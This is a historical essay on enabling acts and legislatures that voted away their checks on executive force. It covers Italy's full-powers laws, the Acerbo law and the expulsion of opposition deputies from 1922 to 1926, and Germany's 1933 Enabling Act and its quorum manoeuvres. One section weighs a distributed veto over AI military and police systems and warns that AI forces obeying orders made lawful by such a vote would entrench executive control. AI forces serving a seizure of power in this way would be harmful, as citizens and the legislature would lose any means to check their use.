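# Enabling acts and legislatures that vote away their checks on executive force

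## How a legislature can give away its control of force

An enabling act is a law by which a legislature transfers lawmaking power, or control of some matter, to the executive (the president, or the prime minister and cabinet). Lawyers also use the phrase for more ordinary statutes, such as those by which American states let towns write their own zoning rules. Historians usually mean the act of March 1933 by which the German Reichstag let Hitler's cabinet make laws on its own.

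Elected assemblies hold many of the legal checks on a country's army and police. Soldiers can remove those checks in a coup by closing the chamber or arresting its members, but an assembly can also vote the checks away. The result is a law that is valid, or is accepted as valid. The government then doesn't need a coup, because officers who follow its orders are obeying the law.

Ermakoff (2008), in *Ruling Oneself Out*, calls such votes collective abdications. He studies two of them: the German act, and the vote of July 1940 that gave Marshal Pétain full executive, legislative and constitutional powers in France. The usual explanations are that members were coerced, that they misjudged what would follow, or that they had adopted an ideology at odds with their own interests. Ermakoff finds all three incomplete or misleading. *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality*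 (2016), a discussion of his book, treats these votes as worse than ordinary bad laws because the legislature cannot reverse them on its own. A parliament can repeal a foolish tax the next year, but if it has given away the power to repeal, it has to ask for that power back.

### The ordinary means of control

DCAF's *Parliaments*, a guide from a Geneva centre for the governance of armies and police forces, lists five functions a legislature uses to influence the use of force. Members write the laws that fix the tasks, organization and powers of the army and police. They approve the funding for both. They question ministers, inspect bases and demand documents. They may approve or block senior appointments, and in many countries they can vote out a government whose security policy they reject. They also debate these matters in public.

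The strength of each control varies greatly between countries. Some parliaments can only approve a defence budget, others can reject or amend it, and a few can write their own. Parliaments' power over military action also varies. DCAF notes that governments often need parliamentary approval to declare war or deploy forces, but Born (2017) classed the parliaments of Belgium and Indonesia as merely consultative on deployments and listed Myanmar and Greece as countries where parliament has no involvement. He counted Sweden's special legislation on deployments abroad among good practices. He also gave two criteria for the army's role at home. Proportionality means that the force matches the security need. Subsidiarity means that soldiers only support the civilian authorities and remain subordinate to them.

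The Venice Commission's *Emergency powers*, a summary of standards from the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, calls for both parliament and the courts to help review a state of emergency, and for emergency measures to be limited in scope and duration. According to Legislationline, a legal database of the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, parliaments should also review emergency laws after the crisis has passed, so that none of them does lasting damage.

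The effect of any of these controls depends partly on what happens when the legislature does nothing. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, a senior minister can make emergency regulations, but they lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days. In Argentina, the president can issue "decrees of necessity and urgency", which stand unless Congress acts to reject them. If the legislature is too divided or frightened to act, the British regulations therefore lapse while the Argentine decrees stay in force, even though both arrangements can be described as parliamentary control.

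DCAF also holds that to oversee the security forces, a parliament needs authority (the legal power), ability (the staff and information) and attitude (members who are willing). An enabling act takes away the authority. If members stopped using that authority long ago, the vote may change little at first, which is one reason it can look harmless.

### Why delegation is normal

A legislature delegates when it lets ministers or agencies make rules under a law but keeps the power to change the law itself. Every modern state relies on delegation. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, notes that executives in parliamentary systems can issue instruments with the same force as acts of parliament, often with some parliamentary involvement. In presidential systems, the executive's lawmaking powers are generally limited or absent.

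The most obvious reason for a legislature to delegate is lack of time. Before 1919 the Church of England needed a separate act of Parliament for almost any change to its legal structure. Of the 217 church bills that reached the House of Commons between 1880 and 1913, only 33 became law, because Parliament had no time for the rest. Settling one archdeacon's salary took nine sessions. In 1919 Parliament let a church assembly draft the measures and kept a vote to accept or reject each one. An army needs far more rules than a church, and it needs some of them quickly.

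A legislature can delegate power without losing control of it if someone can still hold the executive to the terms. Lindseth (2004), writing on the history of delegation, cites John Stuart Mill's view that the proper office of an assembly is "to watch and control the government". In the classical scheme that Lindseth describes, the legislature sets the bounds of the delegated power and the courts strike down whatever is *ultra vires*, or beyond those bounds, which they can do only if the bounds are clear. A Venice Commission (2020) speech on emergency powers accordingly called for crisis laws to state the objectives, contents and scope of any delegation. DCAF likewise wants regulations for the army and police to stay within the limits of the law that authorizes them.

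A decree-law is a rule issued by the executive that has the force of a statute. Unlike a regulation, which must give way to a statute, a decree-law can replace one. Constitute's *Head of government decree power*, part of a database of the world's constitutions, describes the power to issue decree-laws as usually limited to particular circumstances or areas of government activity.

A British bill of 2006 nearly dropped that limit. As introduced, the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Bill would have let ministers amend or repeal any statute by order, including the bill itself once it became law, under only vague restraints. Critics called it the Abolition of Parliament Bill. Before it passed, amendments removed the power to alter the act itself or the Human Rights Act 1998. Protecting the act itself was probably more important, since a minister who can rewrite the terms of a delegation is no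 longer bound by them.

### Five forms of transfer

Legislatures have given away control of force in several ways. From the mildest to the most severe, they are:

1. A standing emergency statute is a permanent law that gives the executive extra powers once it declares that a crisis exists.
2. An open-ended force authorization is a legislature's permission to use military force, with no date on which it ends.
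3. Decree power subject to later approval lets the executive issue decree-laws that bind at once, before the legislature has voted on them.
4. General lawmaking power lets the executive make statutes on most or all subjects without going back to the legislature.
5. Constituent power is the power to make or replace a constitution, as distinct from the power to make laws under it.

The order reflects how much the legislature could still undo. It can repeal an emergency statute or a force authorization, but where the president can veto bills, repeal needs either the signature of the person who holds the power or enough votes to override a veto. Repeal is harder still once troops are in the field. With decree power, the legislature votes on decrees only after they are issued, when the police may already have made arrests. An executive with general lawmaking power can rewrite the laws on the army,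 the police and elections, and so can affect who sits in the next legislature. An executive with constituent power can abolish the legislature.

This ranking is rough. A decree power confined to customs duties is much less dangerous than an emergency statute under which a president may send troops into cities and alone decides when the crisis is over. Governments can also move from one form to another. In India, Indira Gandhi's government obtained a declaration of emergency under the constitution on 25 June 1975 and then ruled largely by ordinance. By 10 August it had a constitutional amendment that barred the courts from reviewing the prime minister's election. Elections can sometimes still end such rule. Gandhi called one in 1977, lost it and resigned.

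### What to ask of each case

Six questions make the cases comparable.

- What did the legislature transfer? A grant may cover one subject, such as wartime prices, or it may name a purpose and leave the subjects open. The widest grants reach the constitution.
- For how long? A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it. Such clauses are old and have often disappointed. In 43 BC a Roman law gave Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus power for five years to make laws and appoint magistrates. The term ran out at the end of 38 BC, and the following year brought a renewal for five more.
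- Who can end it early? The answer may be the legislature alone, a court, or only the executive that holds the power. Here too it matters whether the power lapses or continues if nobody acts.
- Which majority did the vote need? Some transfers need only a simple majority. Those that touch the constitution usually need more, and often a quorum as well, meaning a number of members who must be present for the vote to count.
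- Who was missing? Much of the opposition was in jail when India's parliament passed the amendment of August 1975. Members may also be in exile, in hiding or under a ban, or they may stay away in protest.
- What happened to the army and the police? A law can put them under new command, purge their officers or set up a rival force beside them. It can also mention neither and still hand the executive the means to do all of this later.

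The questions about majorities and absences are connected, because absences can lower the number of votes a change needs. Suppose a chamber has 600 members, and a constitutional change needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members and the votes of two-thirds of those present. 350 members favour the change and 250 oppose it. If everyone attends, the change needs 400 votes and fails. If the police arrest 80 opponents on the way to the chamber, 520 members are present, which still meets the quorum of 400, and the change needs only 347 votes. The same 350 supporters can then pass it with the required two-thirds majority on record.

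### A shared veto over AI forces

AI forces are military or police systems that can apply force, or direct its use, with few or no human personnel. A distributed veto over them requires several independent institutions to consent before anyone uses force. For example, a legislature, a court and a military command might each hold one of three keys needed to authorise it. Such a veto would matter more for machines than for armies of people, because soldiers can refuse an order. American rules on autonomous weapons do not provide one. They rest largely on a Pentagon directive, and the executive can reinterpret, waive or revise such directives without Congress, according to an analyst quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the directive's standard of human judgment into statute and require that operators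 can supervise a system and shut it down, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But those operators and their commanders all belong to the executive. A separate bill comes closer to a distributed veto by requiring approval from Congress. According to the summary from Senator Gillibrand's office, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), it would require the Pentagon to petition Congress before fielding any autonomous weapon, outside a few exceptions such as missile interception. Congress would have to pass a joint resolution, and its permission would last three years. This permission would cover the fielding of a weapon, but Congress would not have to approve each use.

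In lawful self-abolition, a body uses valid procedure to give up power that its founders meant it to hold. A distributed veto is vulnerable to this because it guards mainly against seizure. A leader who wants to take control alone has to win over or defeat every veto holder, so adding holders makes seizure harder, but it helps much less against a vote. If an ordinary statute created the arrangement, a simple majority can repeal it, and the court and the military command then lose their vetoes without being consulted. Members might vote this way in a panic, under threat, or because their own party is in government and they trust it. Machines built to act only on lawful orders offer no protection then, because the orders have become lawful. A later majority that regrets the vote may be able to pass a new law but lack the force to back it, because the executive now controls the machines.

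## Italy, 1922 to 1926: decree power gained in several steps

King Victor Emmanuel III appointed Benito Mussolini prime minister of Italy at the end of October 1922, as armed Fascist squads marched on Rome, rather than use the army against the squads. The Fascists had won only 35 of the 535 seats in the Chamber of Deputies in 1921, so Mussolini relied on other parties' votes to pass every law.

### A constitution open to ordinary law

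The king of Sardinia granted the Statuto Albertino in 1848, and united Italy took it over as its constitution in 1861. In the text reprinted by the legal publisher Giappichelli, the king and two chambers make the laws together, while the king alone holds executive power and commands all land and sea forces. The Statuto had no special amendment procedure, so an ordinary law could change it. A government with a majority in the elected Chamber, the consent of the appointed Senate and the king's signature could alter anything in it, including the powers of parliament.

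The rule that a cabinet needed the Chamber's confidence had even less protection because it rested on custom. Many in the Liberal groups, the loose circles of notables who had governed Italy for sixty years, disliked the rule. Adinolfi (2025), in *The Rise of Mass Parties, Liberal Italy, and the Fascist Dawn (1919–1924)*, describes their wish for a "return to the Statute", meaning cabinets that depended on the king instead of parliament.

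### The full-powers law of December 1922

On 16 November 1922 Mussolini told the deputies that he could have turned their hall into a camp for his squads. The next day they gave him a vote of confidence by roll call, and his treasury minister presented a bill for full powers at the same sitting, according to the records of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The king signed the bill on 3 December.

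The law allowed the government to issue provisions with the force of law until 31 December 1923 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 1922). The government could use this power to simplify taxes and distribute them better, reduce the functions of the state, reorganize its offices and cut spending. The law did not provide for a vote on individual decrees. It required the government to report to parliament on its use of the power by March 1924, three months after the power ended.

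The law had a sunset clause and a list of aims, so Istituto Spiov's *Il fisco il fascismo e il metodo Matteotti* (2025), a commentary on tax law, overstates a little when it describes this as a delegation without constraints. But the aims did little to confine the government. It used the power in October 1923 to amend a 1912 law on the status of army and navy officers (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 1923), and again that December to issue rules on road traffic (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 1924). Officers are arguably part of the administration, but that is harder to argue for road traffic.

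Italian ministers were also used to issuing decree-laws without any such grant. The Senate had amended a 1921 decree-law on housing, and the country's highest court had ruled that any parts a chamber struck out lost their force at once. On 28 November 1922, the day the Senate began debating the full-powers bill, Senator Garofalo complained to the minister that housing commissioners were applying the original text anyway (Senato del Regno, *Tornata del 28 novembre 1922*, 1922).

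Sabbatucci (1989) recounts in *Il ‘suicidio’ della classe dirigente liberale* that Mussolini first tried to get unrestricted power over the electoral system as part of the full-powers law, and then tried to change the system by royal decree. The king refused both times, so the electoral reform had to go through parliament.

### The squads become a militia

The Fascist squads were local bands in black shirts that had spent two years attacking socialists, trade unions and town councils. A royal decree of 14 January 1923 turned them into the Voluntary Militia for National Security, at the state's expense. The militia took its orders from Mussolini as head of the government, although the Statuto gave command of the armed forces to the king. Parliament did not vote on the decree before it took effect. Mussolini therefore had his own official armed force before the Chamber voted on the electoral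 law.

Deputies could still object, and in July 1923 the republican Eugenio Chiesa asked for the militia to be demobilized during elections, in a statement attached to a committee report on the electoral bill. Nothing came of his request. By December 1925 parliament was treating the militia as an ordinary branch of the state. *Tornata del 18 dicembre 1925* (Senato del Regno, 1925) shows the Senate dealing with provisions for militiamen maimed in service and for the families of the dead.

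### The Acerbo law

Giacomo Acerbo, an undersecretary in Mussolini's office, drafted the electoral bill that carries his name. The bill, officially titled "Amendments to the political electoral law" (*Modificazioni alla legge elettorale politica*, Raccolta ufficiale delle leggi e dei decreti, 1923), replaced a system in which each party won seats roughly in proportion to its votes. The list with the most votes nationally would now take 356 of the 535 seats, or two thirds, provided that it passed 25 percent of the vote. The other lists would divide the remaining 179 seats in proportion to their votes in each of fifteen regions. A leading list with just over a quarter of the vote would get 356 seats, compared with about 134 under pure proportional representation.

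In the election of 6 April 1924 the government's list won 60.1 percent of the vote and took its 356 seats, though one stayed empty because a candidate had died. Proportional representation would have given it about 322. A second government list, which ran in four regions to capture some of the seats meant for minorities, won 4.8 percent and 19 seats. The Catholic Popular Party won 9 percent and got 39 seats, compared with about 48 under proportional representation.

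The bonus added few seats in 1924. The law mattered more when the parties drew up their lists. A list could hold at most 356 names, so every candidate on the winning list would get in. A committee of five Fascists chose those names. The government's bill had allowed longer lists, so voters would have eliminated some of the candidates. A Liberal member of the committee that examined the bill proposed the shorter limit as a guarantee for minorities.

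The Fascists had fewer than fifty deputies in the old Chamber, even after merging with the Nationalists, and their Liberal and conservative allies had about three times as many. Sabbatucci counts about 250 Fascists and roughly 108 allies on the government's list. He concludes that, with the second list, Fascism had practically secured an absolute majority before anyone voted.

Violence and fraud also swelled the vote. The government's list did worst in some of the big cities, where the authorities had allowed a measure of freedom. It won 38.4 percent in Milan and 30.4 percent in Palermo, both still above 25 percent. Sabbatucci thinks the list would also have come first in a normal election, against a divided opposition, and would then have taken two thirds of the seats whatever its exact share.

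### Why Liberals and Catholics let it pass

The electoral bill could have failed in July 1923. The Popular Party, founded by the priest Luigi Sturzo in 1919, and the socialists each had about a hundred deputies, according to La Civiltà Cattolica's *La legge elettorale fascista del 1923*. Both favoured proportional representation. Most Liberals wanted to return to single-member constituencies, where a local notable could rely on his own voters.

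The president of the Chamber, Enrico De Nicola, appointed a committee of eighteen to examine the bill. He gave two seats each to two friendly groups of about forty deputies, but only one each to socialist parties of about seventy and fifty. The committee approved the bill by ten votes to eight. Sabbatucci argues that it would have rejected the bill if the seats had been shared fairly. Three of the four former prime ministers on the committee, Giolitti, Orlando and Salandra, sided with the Fascists.

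Debate in the Chamber opened on 10 July. Armed squad members sat openly in the public galleries, and De Nicola let them stay. In the preceding days squads had attacked Catholic organizations, and there were rumours that they would storm parliament if the bill failed. Sturzo, under pressure from the Vatican as well as from the Fascists, had just resigned as leader of the Popular Party. On 15 July Mussolini made a conciliatory speech that conceded nothing of substance. The Popular deputies met at once and voted 41 to 39, by a show of hands that a pro-Fascist member counted, to abstain on the principle of the bill. The Chamber then voted confidence in the government by 303 to 140 and approved the principle of the bill by 235 to 139, with 77 abstentions.

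The closest vote came on 20 July. Ivanoe Bonomi, the fourth former prime minister on the committee, proposed raising the threshold from a quarter of the vote to a third, and he nominally had a majority. Mussolini made the original threshold a matter of confidence and won by 178 to 157. Five days earlier, 216 deputies had opposed the bill or abstained, enough to defeat him if they had all attended and voted against. In the final secret ballot, the bill passed by 223 to 123. Nearly 200 deputies were absent, only about fifty of them on leave or ill. Sabbatucci infers from the numbers that many declared opponents voted in favour when their votes were secret. The Senate passed the bill in November by 165 to 41.

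Fear explains part of this. Luigi Rossi, a former Liberal minister, admitted to the socialist leader Filippo Turati that he feared physical reprisals. Turati thought the opposition was afraid of winning, because the squads would take revenge for a government defeat. Some deputies may also have worried about their seats. *Italian Politics* (1922), a press cable from Rome in the Star (Christchurch), claimed that Mussolini held an undated decree dissolving the Chamber and that 400 members expected to lose their places, though this may have been only a rumour.

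The Liberals had other reasons as well. Giolitti had written in April 1923 that proportional representation was a disaster and that he would vote for a majority system if the government proposed one. He expected a single trial of that system to lead back to single-member constituencies. (A law of early 1925 restored them, but Italy never held an election under it.) Above all, the Liberals believed that holding office would moderate Fascism. In Senato del Regno's *Tornata del 3 dicembre 1924* (1924), a senator recalled that the fairly broad base of the 1922 cabinet had given grounds for hope. Salandra announced that he disliked the electoral system but would vote for it to show confidence in the government.

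Sabbatucci argues that the law destroyed the Liberals as a political force, and so rejects the view that they merged into a new ruling class that protected the same interests. Adinolfi looks further back, to their failure after 1919 to build a mass party that could compete under universal male suffrage. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because politicians without a party of their own had good reason to want places on someone else's electoral list.

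Defeating the bill might have stopped Mussolini. The historian Gaetano Salvemini, then an opponent of the regime, predicted in his diary that if the bill failed, the king would refuse to dissolve the Chamber and the squads would then have to fight the regular army. Sabbatucci finds this plausible, but it is far from certain, since the king had declined to use the army in October 1922.

### The Aventine secession and the laws of 1925 and 1926

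On 30 May 1924 the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti told the new Chamber that the government's list had not won its votes freely. In the speech, published as *Ultimo discorso*, he doubted that the list had reached the percentage needed for its seats. Fascists abducted and killed him on 10 June. Most of the opposition then left the Chamber in a protest known as the Aventine secession. They hoped that the king would dismiss Mussolini, but he did not. On 26 June the Senate voted confidence in the government by 225 to 21.

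*La decadenza dei deputati nella Camera del Regno d'Italia* (Buonomo, 2012) recounts that on 31 December 1924, thirty-three militia commanders went to Mussolini and demanded that he take a harder line or step aside. On 3 January 1925 he took political responsibility for the killing and dared the Chamber to impeach him, though his own majority would have had to bring the charge. That evening the interior minister ordered the prefects, the government's officials in the provinces, to ban opposition meetings and close suspect clubs.

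Buonomo criticizes the secession because it gave up the one thing the opposition still had, a public platform. The secession made little difference to the outcome of ordinary votes, since the two government lists had 374 seats, but it left hardly anyone to speak or vote against the government. In May 1925 the Chamber passed a bill on public security, the law that governs the police, by 220 to 11. On 20 June Mussolini asked it to take up a press bill at ten that night. It agreed by 247 to 44, and nobody asked to speak in the general debate. In December the Senate considered the bill that let the government amend the public-security laws by decree.

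The law of 24 December 1925 on the head of government made Mussolini answerable to the king alone. Neither chamber could put any matter on its agenda without his consent, so parliament could no longer act on its own initiative to take back the powers it had granted. Five days earlier, the justice minister, Alfredo Rocco, had told the Senate that he would not define the regime the new laws would produce (quoted in De Cristofaro 2022, *Rivoluzione, riforme, regime*). Lanchester (2017) likewise describes the Fascist constitutional order as built in increments.

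The law of 31 January 1926 had two parts. One let the government regulate certain matters by royal decree, including the organization of the state's own offices. The other restricted decree-laws to cases of urgent and absolute necessity and required the government to present them to parliament. One speaker in the Senate called this second part the less important of the two, according to Senato del Regno's *Tornata del 14 dicembre 1925* (1925). It was formally stricter than the old practice, because a decree-law now lapsed if parliament did not approve it within two years, but the decree remained in force in the meantime. Unlike the full powers granted in 1922, the 1926 law had no end date.

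### How the opposition lost its seats

Some of the absent deputies tried to return on 16 January 1926, but Fascist members drove them out. Mussolini then announced that they could come back only if they accepted the Fascist revolution, admitted that the secession had failed and disowned anti-Fascists abroad. Three deputies agreed to these terms.

After an attempt on Mussolini's life on 31 October 1926, the government dissolved the opposition parties. On the night of 8 November, police arrested the Communist leader Antonio Gramsci and other Communist deputies, who still had parliamentary immunity. The next afternoon Augusto Turati, the secretary of the Fascist party, moved that 123 deputies had forfeited their seats. Neither the Statuto nor the Chamber's rules provided for forfeiture of this kind. The motion's stated ground was desertion of the Chamber, but it also covered the Communists,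 who had walked out with the others in June 1924 and returned that November. Buonomo suspects that the government added them overnight so that the judges would not have to hold sitting deputies in prison. This is partly guesswork and relies on later testimony from people close to the Fascist leaders.

The motion was not on the agenda, and the rules required a three-quarters majority to add it. The vote was 332 to 10. The president of the Chamber applied the threshold to votes cast, which was the usual practice but open to dispute. Three quarters of all members would have been 402, more than the government had. Even by the president's method, the 123 missing deputies could have blocked the motion by attending and voting no, since 332 votes would then have been 71 percent of the total.

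The Chamber then approved the motion unanimously, according to the official record, although some opponents later claimed to have voted against it. At the same sitting it passed a "defence of the state" bill by 320 to 6 in the final ballot. The bill brought back the death penalty for certain political crimes and set up a special tribunal with militia officers as judges. Giacomo Scotti had voted against the bill in the roll call, and Fascist deputies beat him in the corridor outside. In the Senate 49 members opposed it. The Chamber lasted another twelve years. In December 1938 it approved by acclamation an ordinary bill that replaced it with an unelected Chamber of Fasces and Corporations (Gianfrancesco 2008, *Parlamento e regolamenti parlamentari in epoca fascista*).

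## Germany, March 1933: the Enabling Act

The Reichstag, Germany's elected chamber, gave Adolf Hitler wider powers than Mussolini's in a single vote on 23 March 1933, less than eight weeks after President Paul von Hindenburg had appointed him chancellor. Mussolini had needed four years to get decree power without an end date and to clear the opposition out of parliament.

### Earlier enabling acts

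German governments had made laws without the Reichstag before 1933. In August 1914 the Reichstag let the Bundesrat, a council of the states' governments, order whatever legal measures were necessary to remedy economic damage during the war. Schneider (1953) writes in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* that the Reichstag granted this power willingly, and that the Bundesrat then legislated like a dictator, even on matters only remotely connected with the economy.

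The Weimar Republic, which replaced the monarchy after the war, continued the practice. In *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*, a collection of documents on the act, Morsey (2010) counts six enabling acts and 136 emergency decrees between 1919 and 1923. Parliament passed two especially broad acts in late 1923, during the occupation of the Ruhr and the great inflation. The October act covered financial, economic and social measures, and would lapse if the cabinet or its party composition changed. The December act referred to the distress of people and Reich (the national state), a phrase that Hitler's officials later used in the title of their own act.

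From 1930 the chancellors governed more and more through emergency decrees, which the President issued under Article 48 of the constitution. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930, 34 in 1931 and only 5 in 1932, while the President issued 42 emergency decrees in 1931 and 60 in 1932. By the time Hitler took office, people were used to a parliament that made few of the country's laws.

Earlier enabling acts and emergency decrees gave narrower powers than the 1933 act. The 1923 acts let the cabinet issue ordinances with the force of law, but not statutes. An emergency decree needed the President's signature, the Reichstag could have it revoked, and lawyers disputed whether it could replace the Reichstag's votes on the budget and borrowing. In November 1932 Hitler had spoken of an enabling act with limited tasks and a fixed term. At Hitler's first cabinet meeting, Otto Meissner, the head of the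 President's office, suggested an act confined to fighting unemployment, which would have needed only a simple majority, but the cabinet ended up asking for far broader powers.

### The Reichstag Fire Decree and the police

Hermann Göring, a leading Nazi in the cabinet, also ran the interior ministry of Prussia, by far the largest state, and so commanded its police. On 17 February 1933 he encouraged them to use their firearms freely against the government's opponents. Five days later he created an auxiliary police, recruited from the SA (the Nazi party's mass militia), the SS (its smaller elite guard) and a nationalist veterans' league. As in Italy, a party militia had official standing before parliament voted.

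On the night of 27 February a fire gutted the Reichstag building. The government blamed the Communists, and the next day Hindenburg signed the Decree for the Protection of People and State, usually called the Reichstag Fire Decree. It suspended seven articles of the constitution "until further notice". The police could now go beyond the ordinary legal limits in making arrests, searching homes, reading mail, banning newspapers and meetings, and seizing property. Its second section let the national government temporarily take over the powers of any state government that failed to restore order. The regime never withdrew the decree, although Meissner claimed in his memoirs that it soon had.

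The German states ran their own police. In early March the government used the second section of the Reichstag Fire Decree to send commissioners into nine states, including Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg. Schneider recounts that the commissioners took command of the police and, in practice, of the state governments. The states had therefore largely lost their police before the Reichstag voted on the Enabling Act. Later laws made the loss permanent, and in June 1936 Hitler put Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, in charge of all German police.

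### The five articles

Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, first proposed a text close to the act of December 1923. It would have let the government take the measures it thought necessary in view of the distress of people and state, and depart from the constitution where required. The version the cabinet approved on 20 March was simpler and broader. Its articles did not require any emergency, and the distress appeared only in the title, which German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* translates as "Law to Remove the Distress of the People and the State".

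Article 1 allowed the cabinet to make national laws, including the budget and laws on borrowing. Article 2 allowed these laws to deviate from the constitution as long as they did not affect the institutions of the Reichstag and the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the states. It also left the President's powers "unaffected". Under Article 3, the chancellor, instead of the President, signed and published the laws, which took effect the next day unless they set another date. Article 4 removed the need for parliament's consent to treaties that affected matters of national legislation. Article 5 ended the act on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced "the present" one.

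The act protected three institutions and could expire in two ways. But Article 3 weakened the President's protection, because he could no longer stop a law by refusing to sign it. On 15 March, Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of Hitler's conservative coalition partner, had asked whether the President would take part in making the new laws. Meissner, President Hindenburg's own official, answered that this was unnecessary and that the President would not ask for it.

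### The quorum

A constitutional amendment needed two-thirds of all members to be present and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. The Reichstag elected on 5 March had 647 members, so 432 had to attend. The Nazis had 288 seats and Hugenberg's German National People's Party had 52. Together they had a majority but were 92 short of the required attendance.

Their opponents could therefore have stopped the bill by staying away. The 81 Communists were in custody, in hiding or abroad. If the 120 Social Democrats had also stayed away, 446 members would have remained, and 15 more absences would have left the chamber without a quorum. Either of the two Catholic parties could have supplied those absences alone, since the Bavarian People's Party had 19 members and the Centre had 73.

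Göring told the cabinet that he could secure the majority by having some Social Democrats removed from the hall. This would have reduced the number of votes needed, but, as Schneider points out, it would also have made the quorum harder to reach. On 7 March Göring had suggested taking away free rail passes and allowances from deputies who walked out. Frick's method, a change to the Reichstag's rules of procedure, was more effective.

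The new rule let Göring, as president of the Reichstag, exclude for up to sixty sitting days any member who missed a sitting without leave. Illness was an excuse only if it made attendance impossible. A second clause treated anyone he could exclude under the rule as present, so members who stayed away in protest would have counted toward the quorum. The rule's wording might even have covered jailed deputies, since they had no leave either.

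In committee, the Social Democrat Paul Löbe objected that the change was meant to defeat obstruction. The Nazi rapporteur readily admitted this to the full chamber, although his own party had used obstruction earlier that year. The Centre supported the change because someone else would decide whether it altered the constitution. The chamber adopted it by a large majority at the start of the sitting on 23 March. Schneider argues that the Reichstag abandoned the Weimar constitution with this vote, before it reached the Enabling Act, because the constitution's quorum plainly required members to be physically present.

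Göring did not need the rule in the end, because 94 Social Democrats came and voted. But the rule had already done harm by taking away the opposition's option of boycotting the vote.

### The vote of 23 March

The Reichstag met in the Kroll Opera House. SA and SS men surrounded the building, according to Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's article, also titled *The Enabling Act*, describes others stationed in the chamber. Hitler promised to use the act only for vital measures and said the states would continue to exist. He also said he would inform the Reichstag of his measures from time to time. He ended by telling the members to decide between peace and war.

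After a three-hour break, the Social Democratic leader Otto Wels spoke against the bill. The Centre, which had negotiated with Hitler and received spoken assurances, announced its support, and the smaller parties followed. The second and third readings took about four minutes by Schneider's estimate.

Göring announced 441 votes in favour and 94 against, but a recount raised the votes in favour to 444. The Deutsche Allgemeine Zeitung printed Göring's figures on its front page the next day (reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Enabling Act Adopted*), and some accounts still use them.

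Sources also differ on the absent Social Democrats. USHMM states that the Nazis held all 26 of them in camps. Morsey describes them as arrested or already abroad, which seems more likely, since Schneider counts only nine in custody. German History in Documents and Images says the coalition was 31 votes short once the Communists were gone. That figure is also doubtful, because a two-thirds majority of the remaining 566 members is 378, 38 more than the coalition's 340.

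The 444 votes were about 83 percent of the 538 cast and 68.6 percent of all 647 members. If every absent member, including those excluded, had attended and voted against the bill, and everyone else had voted the same way, it would still have passed with 12 votes more than the two-thirds it needed.

But the exclusions did change what the other parties could achieve by voting no. In a full chamber the bill needed 432 votes, so either the Centre or the Bavarian People's Party could have defeated it alone. With only 538 members voting, it needed 359. If the 72 Centre members who attended had voted no, it would still have passed with 372. The two Catholic parties could now defeat it only by acting together, which would have left it with 353. The percentages also can't show how members would have voted without arrests, armed men in the hall and the threat of worse.

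### Was the act lawful?

Göring made two mistakes when he declared the bill passed. He gave the Reichstag's membership as 566, leaving out the Communists, although no law had yet cancelled their seats. He then calculated two-thirds of 566, took two-thirds of that number, and announced that 252 votes were enough. The correct number was 359, two-thirds of the members present. Neither mistake affected the result. The historian Richard Evans nevertheless regards the refusal to count the Communists toward the quorum as illegal, according to *Enabling Act of 1933*, an online encyclopedia article.

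Keeping the Communists out was unlawful. Even Hans Frank, a Nazi lawyer who had chaired the Reichstag committee on the rights of parliament, later called it a purely revolutionary act. Lawyers have disagreed about whether the exclusion made the Enabling Act void. In January 1947 a French military government court in Germany ruled that the Reichstag had been unlawfully composed because 81 elected members had been shut out. That April a court in Tübingen accepted this ruling but didn't want every law of the period to be void, so it treated the laws made under the act as customary law. In 1952 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice left open whether the act had met the Weimar constitution's requirements, but held that it had been valid at the time because a successful revolution can create new law.

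Schneider asks instead how a lawyer of March 1933 would have judged the act. Most constitutional scholars then believed that a two-thirds majority could change anything, including the republic and parliamentary government. Carl Schmitt had argued in 1928 that the power to amend a constitution did not include the power to destroy it, but few agreed with him before the war. (West Germany's constitution of 1949 adopted a similar limit.) Under the view most scholars held, the act's content was lawful. Schneider thinks that lawyers of the time would also have accepted the vote, because 538 members were present.

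He doesn't accept that fear invalidated it either, since the Social Democrats were under at least as much pressure and still voted no. This argument is weaker because it shows only that a deputy could vote no, and courts often refuse to enforce a promise made under threat even when a braver person would have held out.

The Reichsrat vote is a more serious problem for the act's legality. The chamber approved the bill unanimously and without debate on the same evening. Its members voted on the instructions of their state governments, which the national government controlled by then. In October 1932 the country's constitutional court had ruled that national commissioners could not cast a state's votes in the Reichsrat. Yet commissioners controlled 20 votes, 13 Prussian and 7 Saxon. An amendment needed two-thirds in this chamber as well, so 23 votes could have blocked it. Schneider, who believed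 nobody had raised the point before him, lacked the records to establish whether other votes were also invalid. Commissioners had gone into Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden too, so at least three more votes may well have been invalid.

Few officials asked such questions at the time. The Supreme Court did not challenge the act, and according to USHMM, most judges regarded the government as legitimate.

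### What became of the limits

The protection for the Reichsrat, the states' chamber, failed first. On 31 March, eight days after Hitler promised to preserve the states, the cabinet used the act to bring their parliaments and governments into line. The Reichsrat continued to exist but could no longer oppose anything. The cabinet abolished it by law on 14 February 1934, although Article 2 prohibited this.

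The Reichstag survived in form. The law of 31 March cancelled the Communists' seats, and a decree in July cancelled the Social Democrats' seats. On 14 July 1933 a cabinet law banned all parties except the Nazi party. In the election that November, voters could only accept or reject a single list. According to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*, the Reichstag passed 7 laws after the Enabling Act, while the government made 986. At its last sitting, in April 1942, the members stood to approve a resolution that let Hitler disregard existing law when holding Germans to their duties.

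The Enabling Act was to lapse if another cabinet replaced the present one. This clause was tested in June 1933, when Hugenberg resigned and a Nazi took one of his two ministries. Lawyers generally held that the cabinet was still the same as long as Hitler was chancellor. The act of October 1923 would have been harder to read this way because it also lapsed if the cabinet's party composition changed, a condition the 1933 act omitted.

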